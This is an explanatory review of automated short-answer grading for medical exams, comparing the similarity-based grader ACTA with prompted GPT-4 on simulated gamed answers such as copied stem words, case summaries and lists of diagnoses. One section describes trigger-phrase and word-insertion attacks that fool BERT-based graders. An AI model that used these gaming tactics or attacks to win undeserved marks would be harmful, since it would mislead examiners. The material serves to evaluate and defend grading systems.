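# Can prompted language models detect and score gamed answers that fool similarity-based graders?

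## What is a similarity-based grader, and what is a gamed answer?

Automated short-answer grading uses a computer to mark free-text answers of a few words to a few sentences. Schools and examination boards want it because open questions make test takers produce an answer rather than just recognise one, as in multiple choice, but take people a long time to mark. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) wrote in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* that automated scoring had made it practical to replace multiple-choice questions with short-answer ones in large, high-stakes examinations. They did the work for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which sets examinations for medical students and doctors in the United States.

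A similarity-based grader gives a new answer the same mark as the already marked answer it most resembles. This works well on honest answers, but a test taker who doesn't know the answer can try to game the grader by writing something that merely resembles a correct answer, for instance by copying words from the question or listing several candidate answers. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried such answers on NBME's similarity-based grader and on GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model from 2023, which they gave only a prompt.

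### Two ways to mark an answer by machine

A similarity-based grader marks a new answer by comparing it with answers that have already been marked. Most research has gone into instance-based scoring, in which a model trained on marked answers outputs a mark for the new answer directly.

Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2023), in *Similarity-Based Content Scoring*, illustrate the difference between instance-based and similarity-based graders with a question about the colour of a dog house. A pupil writes that white paint would keep the house from heating up so much. An instance-based grader converts that sentence into numbers and calculates a score of 2 points from those numbers alone. A similarity-based grader also converts a reference answer (white keeps the inside cool) into numbers, computes a similarity of 0.86 between the two answers, and assigns the pupil the reference answer's 2 points.

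In experiments on school science and English questions, Bexte and her co-authors found that the two designs needed about the same number of marked answers, although people had hoped the second would need fewer. The second design's remaining advantage is that a teacher can look up the marked answer that decided the mark. Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023), in *ACTA*, emphasise this property for medical examinations, where students, faculty and the programmes that select residents all have to trust the result.

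### How ACTA marks an answer

Suen and colleagues built a grader called ACTA (Analysis of Clinical Text for Assessment) for NBME. For each question, physicians and nurse practitioners first use a rubric to mark a batch of real answers as correct or incorrect.

The program then turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. ACTA uses Sentence-BERT for this, a neural network that takes in one text and outputs one such list. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, the program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

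similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the two arrows' lengths, so that only direction affects the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

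Embeddings improve on the older method of counting shared words. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) notes that word counts can favour an answer that borrows the reference answer's vocabulary but reverses cause and effect, and can miss a correct answer in different words. But off-the-shelf embeddings are still a poor guide to marks. In *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues compared 2,273 answers from a computer science course with the expected answers. The correlation between similarity and human grade was between 0.48 and 0.54 for the four embedding models they tried. The lowest correlation came from the small model that ACTA starts from, which produces embeddings of 384 numbers. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten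 Physics Solutions* (2026) reports that embeddings of physics answers also carry some information about the grade, but that two answers with high similarity do not necessarily deserve the same one.

So Suen and colleagues retrain the embedding on marks, by a method known as contrastive learning. They pair every marked answer with every other answer to the same question. A pair gets the label *y* = 1 if both answers have the same mark and *y* = 0 if the marks differ. With distance *d* = 1 − similarity, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

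L = y · d² + (1 − y) · max(0, 0.5 − d)²

Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 have a distance of 0.1. If they have the same mark, the loss is only 0.01, and training moves them slightly closer. If one is correct and the other incorrect, the loss is 0.4², or 0.16, and training pushes them apart much harder. It stops pushing once the distance reaches 0.5, called the margin, so it can concentrate on pairs that are still too close. Two incorrect answers count as having the same mark even if their errors differ, so training also pulls unrelated wrong diagnoses together.

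ACTA takes this general method from *Similarity-Based Content Scoring* (Bexte, Horbach and Zesch, 2022), an earlier paper with the same main title. On ten school questions with about 2,000 answers each, that paper's nearest-answer grader agreed with human markers at 0.45 before retraining and 0.72 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Retraining on one question did not transfer well to another.

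To mark a new answer, ACTA embeds it, computes its similarity to every marked answer to the same question, and takes the highest value. If that value is at least 0.95, ACTA gives the new answer the same mark as the most similar marked answer. Otherwise, ACTA assigns no mark and passes the answer to a human.

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues published a question that can illustrate this. Its stem, or case description, presents a previously healthy 26-year-old man with three days of tingling in his fingers and toes and growing weakness in his legs. He had a respiratory infection two weeks earlier, and his deep tendon reflexes are absent. The question is "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the accepted answers include "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy". Suppose human markers have also rejected "myasthenia gravis". The new answers and all similarity values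 in this table are invented.

| New answer | Nearest marked answer | Its mark | Similarity (invented) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acute immune polyneuropathy | acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy | correct | 0.98 | correct |
| myasthenia | myasthenia gravis | incorrect | 0.97 | incorrect |
| Landry's paralysis | Guillain-Barré syndrome | correct | 0.71 | goes to a human |

ACTA marks the wrong diagnosis as incorrect because it is similar to an answer that humans have already rejected, so the program does not have to establish that it differs from the right one. Landry's paralysis is an old name for Guillain-Barré syndrome, and a physician would presumably give it credit, but ACTA can't because no answer in the marked pool is similar enough.

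### What a prompted language model does instead

A general-purpose language model can grade without a pool of marked answers. The examiner writes an instruction, adds the question and the student's answer, and asks for a mark. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tried three versions of this with GPT-4. The version that worked best supplied only the question and the student's answer. The other two added examples of correct answers, and one of them left out the question. The model judges the answer using the text it is given and whatever it learned about medicine in training. It doesn't measure how close the answer is to earlier ones or copy the mark of a similar answer.

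This difference matters for gaming because ACTA's calculation leaves the question out. ACTA uses the question only to select the right pool of marked answers, then compares the student's answer with those. If a student repeats the patient's symptoms from the question, ACTA has no question text to check them against. A language model with the question in its prompt could in principle tell a restated symptom from a diagnosis, though how reliably it does so has to be tested. However, an examiner can inspect ACTA's nearest neighbour and know that it determined the mark, whereas a language model can at most write a rationale, which may be plausible without being the real cause of the mark.

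### Where similarity-based grading is in use

The simplest similarity-based grader gives an answer the mark that human coders have already given to an identical answer. PISA, the OECD's international test of school pupils, has marked some answers this way since 2018, according to the *ReCo* project page of DIPF, a German institute for education research. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) reports that this matching marked about 25% of the text answers in the 2018 round. A newer DIPF method also accepts small differences between the two texts, and DIPF says that the OECD plans to use it operationally. *Down the cascades of Omethi* reports a trial on 3.8 million PISA answers in eleven languages, in which lexical matching came first, retrained language models marked some of the answers that matching could not, and humans marked the rest. The teaching platform Cadmus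 by default marks a short answer as correct if it is at least 80% similar to an accepted one, and teachers can change this threshold, but not to below 50%.

Judging by their descriptions, the matching systems in PISA and at Cadmus compare wording, not meaning. Exact matching is very hard to game because an answer must match one that humans have already credited, but it leaves most of the marking to humans. Looser matching saves more labour and accepts more paraphrases, but it also makes it easier for answers that only look right to earn credit.

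Less is publicly documented about embedding-based grading in high-stakes examinations. *Leveraging technology to keep assessments up-to-date, relevant and flexible without sacrificing quality*, an undated article on NBME's website, describes automated short-answer scoring as something NBME is exploring, which does not confirm that ACTA awards marks. The research is close to practice, however. The answers in the 2025 experiments came from an end-of-semester medicine examination that many medical schools in the US and Canada use, and Suen and colleagues designed ACTA as a hybrid in which human experts also review examinees who score near or below the passing standard.

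### What makes an answer a gamed one

In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) use a definition of gaming from earlier work at the testing company Pearson. Gaming is answering by "construct-irrelevant" means, so that the result hides or distorts what the person can do. The construct is what the test is meant to measure. They study candidates for the Pearson Test of English who memorise essays with blanks and fill them with a few words from the question on the day. After Pearson released software to detect this, the share of essays it caught fell steadily over the following months, and the researchers found candidates moving to new templates.

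For short answers, a gamed answer is one written to earn credit from the grader without showing the knowledge the question tests. In the example of the patient with tingling fingers, a student who writes "myasthenia gravis" and believes it is right has made a mistake. An unsure student who writes "Guillain-Barré syndrome" has guessed, but the answer still gives one diagnosis and deserves the mark. "Landry's paralysis" is an unusual but legitimate answer. By contrast, "Tingling progressive weakness reflexes absent" repeats the examiner's words without naming a disease, and so does a summary of the case. "Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis, multiple sclerosis" is a mixed answer, which contains the correct diagnosis but leaves the examiner to pick it out.

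Gaming is defined partly by the student's intention, but a grader has only the text. An off-topic answer may come from a student who misread the question or typed in the wrong box, so Samant and colleagues do not count off-topic answers as gaming in the strict sense. Under NBME's operational guidelines, an answer that combines correct and incorrect diagnoses is scored as incorrect, whatever the student intended. An examination that gave partial credit for such answers would have to score the same text differently. Artificial gamed answers can also turn out to be correct. When Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues made them by methods such as sampling words from the stem, three exactly matched real correct answers. The team labelled those three as incorrect like the rest and accepted the small error.

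### How to count a grader's errors

Suppose that 100 students answer honestly, that 65 of them deserve credit, and that the grader accepts 66 answers, 64 rightly and 2 wrongly. (These counts are invented.) Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right to accept, here 64 of 66, or 97%. Recall is the share of deserving answers that the grader accepts, 64 of 65, or 98%. F1 combines the two:

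F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.98. The false positive rate is the share of answers deserving no credit that the grader marks correct, here 2 of 35, or 6%.

When most answers are correct, F1 can be high even for a grader that accepts many wrong ones. A program that accepted all 100 answers would have an F1 of 0.79, despite a false positive rate of 100%. Suen and colleagues included such a program as a baseline, and its F1 was 0.79 on both of their sets of medical answers.

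Suen and colleagues measured ACTA's F1 on genuine answers at 0.985 on the first dataset and 0.98 on the second, averaged over five different splits of the data. Those figures cover only the answers ACTA graded, so they mean little without the number it left to humans. On the second dataset, with the most training data and a threshold of 0.95, ACTA left 172 of roughly 2,500 test answers to humans, and its F1 on the rest was 0.972. Without contrastive training, its F1 was 0.997, but it left 684 answers to humans. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 removed practically all of the human marking and kept F1 above 0.93, so a low threshold seems to work well on genuine answers.

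A grader's results on gamed answers need to be reported separately from its results on genuine ones. No gamed answer deserves credit, so precision and recall are uninformative for this group, and only the false positive rate is useful. If the two groups are pooled, F1 depends on how many gamed answers are included. Adding 20 gamed answers to the 100 genuine ones lowers F1 from 0.98 to 0.92 if the grader accepts 8 of the gamed answers. With 200 gamed answers and the same acceptance rate, F1 would fall to about 0.61, although the grader has not changed. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues accordingly report F1 for genuine answers and the false positive rate for gamed ones. In their test, ACTA had an F1 of 0.9845 on the genuine answers and accepted between 6% and 44% of the gamed ones, depending on the strategy.

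## Which gamed answers does a similarity-based grader accept, and why?

In published tests on medical questions, lists of candidate answers fooled a similarity-based grader most often. Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues (2025) tried six strategies on such a grader in *The vulnerability of AI-based scoring systems to gaming strategies*, a case study in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. Listing several answers, only one of them correct, earned credit 57% of the time. The other five strategies each earned credit between 6% and 16% of the time. Four of these took words from the question stem: random words, a run of consecutive words, random medical terms, and keywords chosen by a content expert. The fifth used a summary of the stem by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. This account comes from a summary by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the case study.

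Even the expert's keywords stayed within the 6% to 16% range, so knowing which symptoms matter helped test takers little. They gained much more from having the right answer somewhere in the text.

### How often ACTA accepted gamed answers

In their follow-up, Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues simulated three kinds of gamed answer to 71 questions from the medicine examination. For the first kind, a program drew words from the stem, skipping function words such as "the" and "of". Some versions took consecutive words, some took scattered words, and others took only words that also appear on a general list of medical terms. For the second kind, ChatGPT summarised the case. The third kind was the mixed answer, such as "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease bronchiectasis", which runs together two lung conditions, of which only bronchiectasis is correct.

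These recipes produced far too much text to use in full, so the researchers kept a random 5% of each kind. They trained ACTA on 70% of the genuine answers and no gamed ones, then used it to mark the simulated answers.

| Kind of gamed answer | Number tested | Average per question | ACTA's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the stem | 14,657 | 206 | 0.061 |
| Case summary | 573 | 8 | 0.189 |
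| Mixed answer | 584 | 8 | 0.435 |

ACTA accepted about 890 of the stem-word answers, 110 of the summaries and 250 of the mixed answers. The overall acceptance rate is about 8%, but this understates how well two of the three kinds work, because 93% of the simulated answers are of the kind accepted at the lowest rate.

The rate for mixed answers is lower than the 57% in the case study. If the 584 answers were independent, chance would move the rate by only about 4 percentage points either way, so the gap may come from the questions or from how each team built its lists. However, answers to the same question aren't fully independent.

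A student who didn't know the answers to 20 questions could expect about one undeserved mark from copying stem words, or about four from writing summaries as good as ChatGPT's. The 0.435 for mixed answers applies instead to a student who knows enough to include the right diagnosis, because every simulated list contained a correct answer.

Suppose that such a student has narrowed the diagnosis to four equally likely candidates. Writing down one of them earns credit 25% of the time, and listing all four would earn it about 44% of the time. With three candidates the comparison is 33% against 44%, so listing still pays. With two it is 50% against 44%, and the student would do better to guess. At the case study's rate of 57%, listing would pay even with two. (All this assumes that short and long lists fool the grader equally often, which may be false.)

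The table also doesn't show how much of a marker's time gamed answers would take up. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't report how many gamed answers ACTA passed to a human, who would presumably reject a list. So the 56.5% of mixed answers that ACTA did not accept may include both automatic rejections and answers that a human would have to mark.

All of these answers are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and real test takers may be cleverer or clumsier than a program that samples words. The three kinds also leave out deliberately generic answers, such as "heart disease" in place of a particular kind of heart failure, which Suen and colleagues had already named as a strategy to investigate. A student could give such an answer without copying or listing anything, and could easily pass it off as an honest attempt.

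### How each kind gets through

ACTA gives a gamed answer credit if its nearest neighbour is correct and above the similarity threshold. It does not check whether the answer names a diagnosis, or whether it names only one. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues did not trace ACTA's individual errors to the neighbours that caused them, so the explanations below are inferred from how the grader works.

When stem-word answers are accepted, it is probably because they share vocabulary with the correct answer. Many correct answers contain words from the case or closely related ones. For example, one question in the NBME data describes a patient with sleepiness and weight gain, and the correct answer is "sleep study". An answer made of words from that stem has something in common with the correct answer even if the student hasn't reasoned about the case. But random sampling mostly picks words that don't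 suggest any particular answer, such as "emergency" or "temperature", which may be why only 6% of these answers succeed.

A summary of the case concentrates the relevant words, and its meaning is close to that of the diagnosis because the examiner wrote the case to suggest that diagnosis. The two embeddings should therefore be close. One simulated summary was "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" (the breakdown of red blood cells). The correct answer, "Hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency", adds the cause, an inherited enzyme deficiency. A physician would see that the summary lacks this cause, but an embedding model could easily put the two texts close together. It isn't known whether ACTA accepted this particular summary.

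A summary will also resemble some of the wrong diagnoses in the pool, so the result depends on which neighbour is nearest. A faithful summary of a well-written case should be closer to the right diagnosis than to the wrong ones, so better summaries are likely to fool the grader more often.

A mixed answer contains the correct answer word for word. To see how far this alone would carry it, take the embeddings of a correct answer *u* and a wrong answer *v*, both scaled to length 1, and let *c* be the similarity between them. If the embedding of the two-item list lay exactly halfway between the two, its similarity to the correct answer would be:

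similarity(u, u + v) = √((1 + c) / 2)

For *c* = 0.5 this is 0.87. The list is much closer to the correct answer than the wrong answer alone was, but its similarity is still below ACTA's threshold of 0.95, which would require *c* to be at least 0.805. ACTA is trained to keep correct and incorrect answers at a similarity of no more than 0.5, so on this simple picture most two-item lists should go to a human. The halfway point is also equally close to the wrong answer, so a lower threshold would leave the mark to chance.

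If ACTA applied its usual threshold in this test, the retraining on marks is the most likely reason many of the lists moved past the halfway point. Most honest answers presumably name one thing, so the network has few or no examples of answers that contain "bronchiectasis" but were marked incorrect. It can reduce its loss by placing every text with that word close to the correct answers, whatever else the text contains. Nothing penalises this shortcut if the training data contains no lists.

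### Why some questions are easier to game

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues plotted the embeddings of correct, incorrect and gamed answers for two of the questions. Each ACTA embedding contains hundreds of numbers, too many to draw, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points spread out most. The plots show each answer's position along the first two of these directions.

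The gamed answers overlap considerably with the correct ones in the first plot but lie mostly apart from the genuine answers in the second. The researchers conclude that a grader would probably misclassify more gamed answers to the first question than to the second. They give no false positive rate for either question, so this difference is inferred from the plots, not measured.

The second plot is better evidence than the first. Flattening an embedding to two dimensions can make distant points look close, just as two stars that are far apart can look adjacent in the night sky, but it can't make close points look far apart. Gamed answers that are separate from the correct ones in two dimensions are therefore also separate in the full embedding. Those that overlap in the first plot may still be separate in a dimension the plot leaves out.

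The wording of the correct answer is one plausible reason for the difference. The stem is unlikely to contain any part of a proper name such as "Guillain-Barré syndrome", but it may contain half the words of a descriptive phrase such as "hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency". The pool of marked answers probably matters too. On a hard question, some honest students will have written a symptom or a vague description, and human markers will have rejected it. ACTA can then match a stem-word answer or a summary to those rejected answers. On an easy question, where nearly everyone names the disease, the pool may contain no such answers.

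Suen and colleagues suggest that examiners could set stricter similarity thresholds for questions on which the grader makes more errors. This rule is sensible for honest answers, but it would miss a question that ACTA marks almost perfectly in normal use if the correct answers are close to a summary of the case. To find such questions, an examination board would have to test the grader with gamed answers for each question.

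### Do fewer odd answers reach a human?

ACTA's main safeguard against strange answers is that it can decline to mark them. Contrastive training makes the grader more useful but also makes it decline less often. The figures below come from Suen and colleagues' experiments on their second dataset, with about 2,500 test answers and a threshold of 0.95.

| Share of data used for training | Left to humans, without contrastive training | Left to humans, with it | F1 with it |
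|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 970 | 734 | 0.991 |
| 40% | 835 | 497 | 0.991 |
| 60% | 743 | 274 | 0.978 |
| 80% | 684 | 172 | 0.972 |

Contrastive training cuts human marking by about a quarter with the least data and by three quarters with the most. F1 on the answers that ACTA marks also falls, whereas without contrastive training it stays at 0.997 or above for every amount of data.

In the bottom row, the untrained version marks about 1,820 answers and the trained version about 2,330. If about 65% of the answers in each group deserve credit, as in the whole dataset, a rough calculation from the F1 figures gives about 7 errors for the untrained version and about 85 for the trained one. If the two versions do equally well on the answers they both mark, the trained version gets roughly 15% of the 510 or so additional answers wrong. These additional answers are honest but unusual, and the untrained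 version would have passed them to a human.

Gamed answers are unusual almost by definition, so a grader that sends answers without close neighbours to a human might send these too. Training the embedding to group answers by their mark may make this less likely. The trained embedding will tend to represent how much a text looks like a correct answer, and less of what it specifically says, so a list or a case summary is likely to have close neighbours there.

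This inference may be wrong, because the training also pulls all the incorrect answers together, and some gamed answers may land among them. ACTA would then reject those gamed answers automatically, and the training would have helped. Suen and colleagues tested only genuine answers, and the follow-up reports undefended rates for one version of ACTA, with no untrained version for comparison. Marking the same 15,814 simulated answers with the trained and untrained versions, and counting how many each accepts, rejects and passes on, would show whether the training helps.

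### Earlier attacks on other kinds of grader

Researchers had fooled automated short-answer graders well before the NBME studies, but mostly graders that work differently from ACTA. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested two instance-based graders on ten school questions in science and English. One was a support vector machine, a statistical classifier that used short sequences of characters and words, and the other was a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word. The researchers used 25 methods to generate 25,000 nonsense answers and counted an answer as accepted if it earned any credit. On average, the classifier rejected about 77% of them and the network only 53%.

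The classifier gave full marks to the string in the title. On one chemistry question, it accepted more than 90% of answers made of random characters. Ding and colleagues traced this to pairs of letters. The string contains "ns", "nv" and "kg", which are common in correct answers because "ns" and "nv" occur in words like "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is a unit of mass. ACTA does not count letter pairs, so this result is not evidence that ACTA would accept random letters. Neither NBME study tested such answers.

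Two other findings bear more directly on the medical grader. Both systems accepted nonsense more readily when its words came from students' answers to the question than when they came from general English text, which fits the shared-vocabulary explanation. Vulnerability again varied by question. The classifier did worst on a chemistry question and the network on a physics question, so vulnerability seems to depend on the combination of grader and question.

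Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, attacked a grader built on BERT, a pretrained language model. The grader compares a student's answer with a reference answer and classifies the student's answer as correct, incorrect or contradictory. The researchers call this approach similarity-based, although it doesn't find the most similar marked answer and copy its mark.

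Their attack searches for a short trigger phrase that a student can put in front of any incorrect answer to get it marked correct. One question asked how a girl could tell which of two minerals is harder. The grader rejected "that it stay the scratch" but accepted "none exits that it stay the scratch". On questions the grader had not seen in training, it marked 27.4% of incorrect answers as correct without a trigger, and 37.5% with the trigger "none would". Filighera and colleagues point out that with that trigger, a student who answers only 20% of the questions correctly would reach a pass mark of 50%.

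These phrases were found using a different set of questions from the one the grader was trained on, and some of them worked even better on a second, separately trained copy of the grader. Keeping the model and its training data secret is therefore a weak defence.

Trigger phrases look strange to a human reader, so an attack from 2023 instead inserted adjectives and adverbs at natural places in incorrect answers. The attacker first queried the grader to learn which words push it towards "correct". The attack lowered the accuracy of two trained classifiers, BERT and a related model called T5, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Human graders found the altered answers less natural, but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating.

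Retraining ACTA on marks could leave it open to similar tricks, since it too learns whatever cues separate right from wrong answers in the training data. But a student would have to discover those cues, for example by experimenting on a substitute model or a practice system that uses the same grader. To write a mixed answer, a student needs only a rough idea of what the diagnosis might be.

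## How well did GPT-4 score the answers that fooled the medical grader?

GPT-4 accepted far fewer mixed answers and case summaries than ACTA did, but more answers made of words from the stem. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 answers of each kind. It marked 1 mixed answer, 3 summaries and 11 stem-word answers as correct, whereas ACTA accepted mixed answers most often and stem-word answers least often.

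The researchers conclude in their abstract that GPT-4 "has shown promise in recognizing and scoring gaming strategies effectively". The results support the claim about scoring for two of the three kinds of gamed answer. They provide much less support for the claim about recognising, because nobody asked GPT-4 whether an answer was gamed.

### The experiment

The researchers gave GPT-4 a question and a student's answer and asked it to score the answer. They tested one set of answers for each of the three kinds of gamed answer, and a fourth set of genuine answers from the medicine examination. They say they limited each set to 100 answers because they lacked resources.

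The paper reports results only for this prompt because it performed best overall of the three tested. If that comparison used the same answers as the reported results, those results probably slightly overstate the prompt's performance, since part of its lead may have been luck.

None of the gamed answers deserves credit, so the paper's accuracy and true negative rate for them are equal, and the false positive rate is one minus that number. For summaries, the table gives a false positive rate of 0.03 and the text gives 0.028. A rate of 0.028 is impossible with exactly 100 answers, but two errors in 71 answers or three in 107 would produce it, so this set may have been a different size. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion below.

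A bigger gap is that the researchers did not publish the prompt. If it stated NBME's rule that a list containing a wrong diagnosis is incorrect, the result for lists shows that GPT-4 can follow a marking rule. If it didn't, GPT-4 marked lists strictly without being told to, and a slightly different prompt might make it more lenient. An examination board repeating the experiment would have to write its own prompt and couldn't assume the same result.

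### How much can 100 answers show?

With so few answers, the true error rates could be quite different from the observed ones. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If GPT-4 accepts each gamed answer with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *i* errors in *n* answers is:

P(i errors) = C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* answers are errors. For *k* observed errors, the interval's upper end is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the value at which *k* or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

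GPT-4 made one error on the mixed answers. If its true error rate were 5.45%, it would make no errors in 100 answers about 0.4% of the time and exactly one about 2.1% of the time. These add up to 2.5%, so the upper end of the confidence interval is about 5.4%, which means GPT-4 might actually accept one list in 20.

The table shows these intervals, which the paper does not report, next to ACTA's rates. The last column gives ACTA's rates after adversarial training, in which the researchers added gamed answers, labelled as wrong, to its training data.

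| Kind of gamed answer | GPT-4's false positive rate | 95% interval | ACTA before adversarial training | ACTA after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the stem | 0.11 | 0.056 to 0.188 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Case summary | 0.03 | 0.006 to 0.085 | 0.189 | 0.036 |
| Mixed answer | 0.01 | 0.0003 to 0.054 | 0.435 | 0.041 |

GPT-4 is clearly better than undefended ACTA on summaries and mixed answers. Even the upper ends of GPT-4's intervals are less than half of ACTA's rate for summaries and about an eighth of ACTA's rate for mixed answers.

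On stem words, GPT-4 is clearly worse than trained ACTA and may be worse than undefended ACTA. A grader with undefended ACTA's 6.1% error rate would make 11 or more errors in 100 answers about 4% of the time. This suggests a difference, but 6.1% is just inside GPT-4's interval.

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also write that GPT-4 did better on mixed answers than adversarial training did. GPT-4's observed error rate was lower, at 1% compared with 4.1% for trained ACTA, but this is weak evidence. The researchers tested trained ACTA on 30% of the simulated answers, or about 175 lists, so 4.1% is only about seven errors. If the two graders had the same true error rate and made eight errors in total, GPT-4 would make at most one of them about 15% of the time. On summaries, the rates of 3% and 3.6% are practically the same.

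The mix of gamed answers determines which grader looks better overall. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4 would accept 5% and undefended ACTA 23%. On the researchers' simulated pool, which is mostly stem words, GPT-4 would accept about 10% and ACTA about 8%. Nobody knows what mix real students would produce, so neither set of figures is a good forecast.

Against ACTA, a student who had narrowed the diagnosis to four equally likely candidates did better to list them all than to pick one. Against GPT-4, the same student would do better to pick one, which would earn credit 25% of the time, compared with about 1% for listing all four. A student with no idea of the diagnosis could still copy words from the stem and expect about two undeserved marks on 20 questions from GPT-4, compared with about one from ACTA.

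The intervals account only for random variation in sampling from this pool of simulated answers to 71 questions, not for how results might differ with new questions or better gaming.

A language model can give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and the NBME team reports only one set of GPT-4 results. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B mark each of a set of school science answers ten times. All ten runs agreed on correct or incorrect for 85.6% of the answers, the share that met a threshold of 95% agreement. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* uses repeated runs for the same reason, with three models each scoring 996 answers three times. GPT-4 may have been more consistent than Qwen on the medical questions, but a single run can't show that.

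### What happened to the genuine answers

GPT-4's results on honest students' answers matter as much as its results on gamed ones, because a grader that rejected everything would also reject every gamed answer. On the honest students' answers, GPT-4's accuracy was 0.93, its precision was 0.97 and its false positive rate was 0.06.

The paper doesn't give the underlying counts or the recall, but its reported accuracy, false positive rate and precision are enough to estimate them. An accuracy of 0.93 on 100 answers means seven errors. Two of these must have been wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, because no other number fits the reported precision of 0.97. With two, the false positive rate of 0.06 implies about 33 wrong answers in the sample and 67 right ones. GPT-4 then rejected five of the right answers and accepted 62, which gives a precision of 62/64, or 0.97. With one wrong acceptance the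 precision would have been about 0.99, and with three it would have been at most 0.94.

| Reconstructed counts | GPT-4 accepted | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer deserved credit (about 67) | 62 | 5 |
| Answer deserved no credit (about 33) | 2 | 31 |

Recall was therefore about 62/67, or just under 0.93, and F1 was about 0.95. Because the published figures are rounded, the sample could contain anywhere from 31 to 36 wrong answers, but recall is between 0.92 and 0.93 for any count in that range.

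GPT-4 denied credit to roughly one correct answer in 13. With only five such errors in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 17%. The false positive rate on genuine wrong answers is even less certain because it is based on only two errors, and its interval runs from under 1% to about 20%.

ACTA seems to do better than GPT-4 on genuine answers. Its F1 of 0.9845 corresponds to about 2 errors per 100 answers, if about two thirds of the answers are correct. GPT-4 made 7, with an interval of about 3 to 14. But the comparison may be unfair to GPT-4, which had to mark every answer, while ACTA's figure may leave out the difficult answers it passed to humans, as in the earlier study.

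Taken at face value, these figures make GPT-4 a doubtful replacement for ACTA. It would make about five more errors than ACTA per 100 genuine answers and about 42 fewer per 100 mixed answers. If all errors count equally, switching would be worthwhile only if more than about one answer in ten were mixed. For case summaries, the threshold is about one in four. Gaming on that scale seems unlikely in a supervised medical examination, though students might take it up if they heard that it worked.

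### Scoring an answer and detecting gaming

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues describe GPT-4 as a way to "detect gaming strategies", but in all three of their prompts they asked it only for a score. If a patient has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a student who answers "myasthenia gravis" in good faith and a student who copies out the patient's symptoms should both be marked incorrect. GPT-4 can give both answers the right mark without distinguishing the honest mistake from the gamed answer.

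A model can also detect gaming and still score the answer wrongly. For example, it might recognise that "Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis, multiple sclerosis" is an attempt to cover every possibility, but give credit because the list includes the right diagnosis.

An examination board doesn't need to detect gaming if it only wants correct marks, but it does if it wants to know how common gaming is or to investigate particular candidates. A list of rejected answers is little use for either purpose. In an invented example, an examination produces 1,000 genuine answers, 650 of them right, and 20 mixed answers. At its observed rates, GPT-4 would reject about 330 genuine wrong answers, 50 genuine right ones and all or nearly all of the mixed ones. Only about 5% of the rejected answers would be gamed.

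GPT-4 wrote rationales for its marks, and the researchers read these to find out why it made mistakes. They don't report how often the rationales for correctly rejected answers mentioned copying or listing. That count would have been weak evidence of whether GPT-4 recognized these tactics, since a rationale needn't reflect what produced the mark.

Samant and colleagues describe a Pearson detector for memorised essay templates that runs separately from the program that scores the essays. On 106 test essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that human experts had labelled as heavily templated, a recall of 58%, and none of the other 51. Pearson deliberately set it to miss cases rather than accuse honest candidates. All 32 flags were correct, but with so few flags the true precision could still be as low as 89%, so an examiner would need more evidence before penalising anyone.

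Detection is also hard for people. In a separate exercise at Pearson, two readings of 4,000 essays agreed in only 77% of cases on whether an essay used a template. Samant and colleagues explain that markers often give a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and become suspicious only after reading nearly the same words several times. A model that sees one answer at a time, as GPT-4 did, can't notice this repetition. This matters less for short medical answers, because a list of diagnoses is suspicious by itself, but it would make it harder to detect a stock phrase that many candidates had learned.

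At least one study, Zhang, Baker and McLaren's *LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System in Self-Explanation* (2025), has compared a prompted language model with a method based on sentence embeddings for detecting gaming. The students were playing a mathematics learning game that required them to explain their reasoning in their own words. The embedding method detected gaming better and was more conservative, even though the same underlying technique is easy to fool when ACTA uses it to award marks. But gaming in that setting is mostly a sign that a student has stopped trying, and such answers probably look different from a medical student's carefully chosen list. So the result doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done on the NBME answers, though it is a reason not to assume that prompting is the best way to detect gaming.

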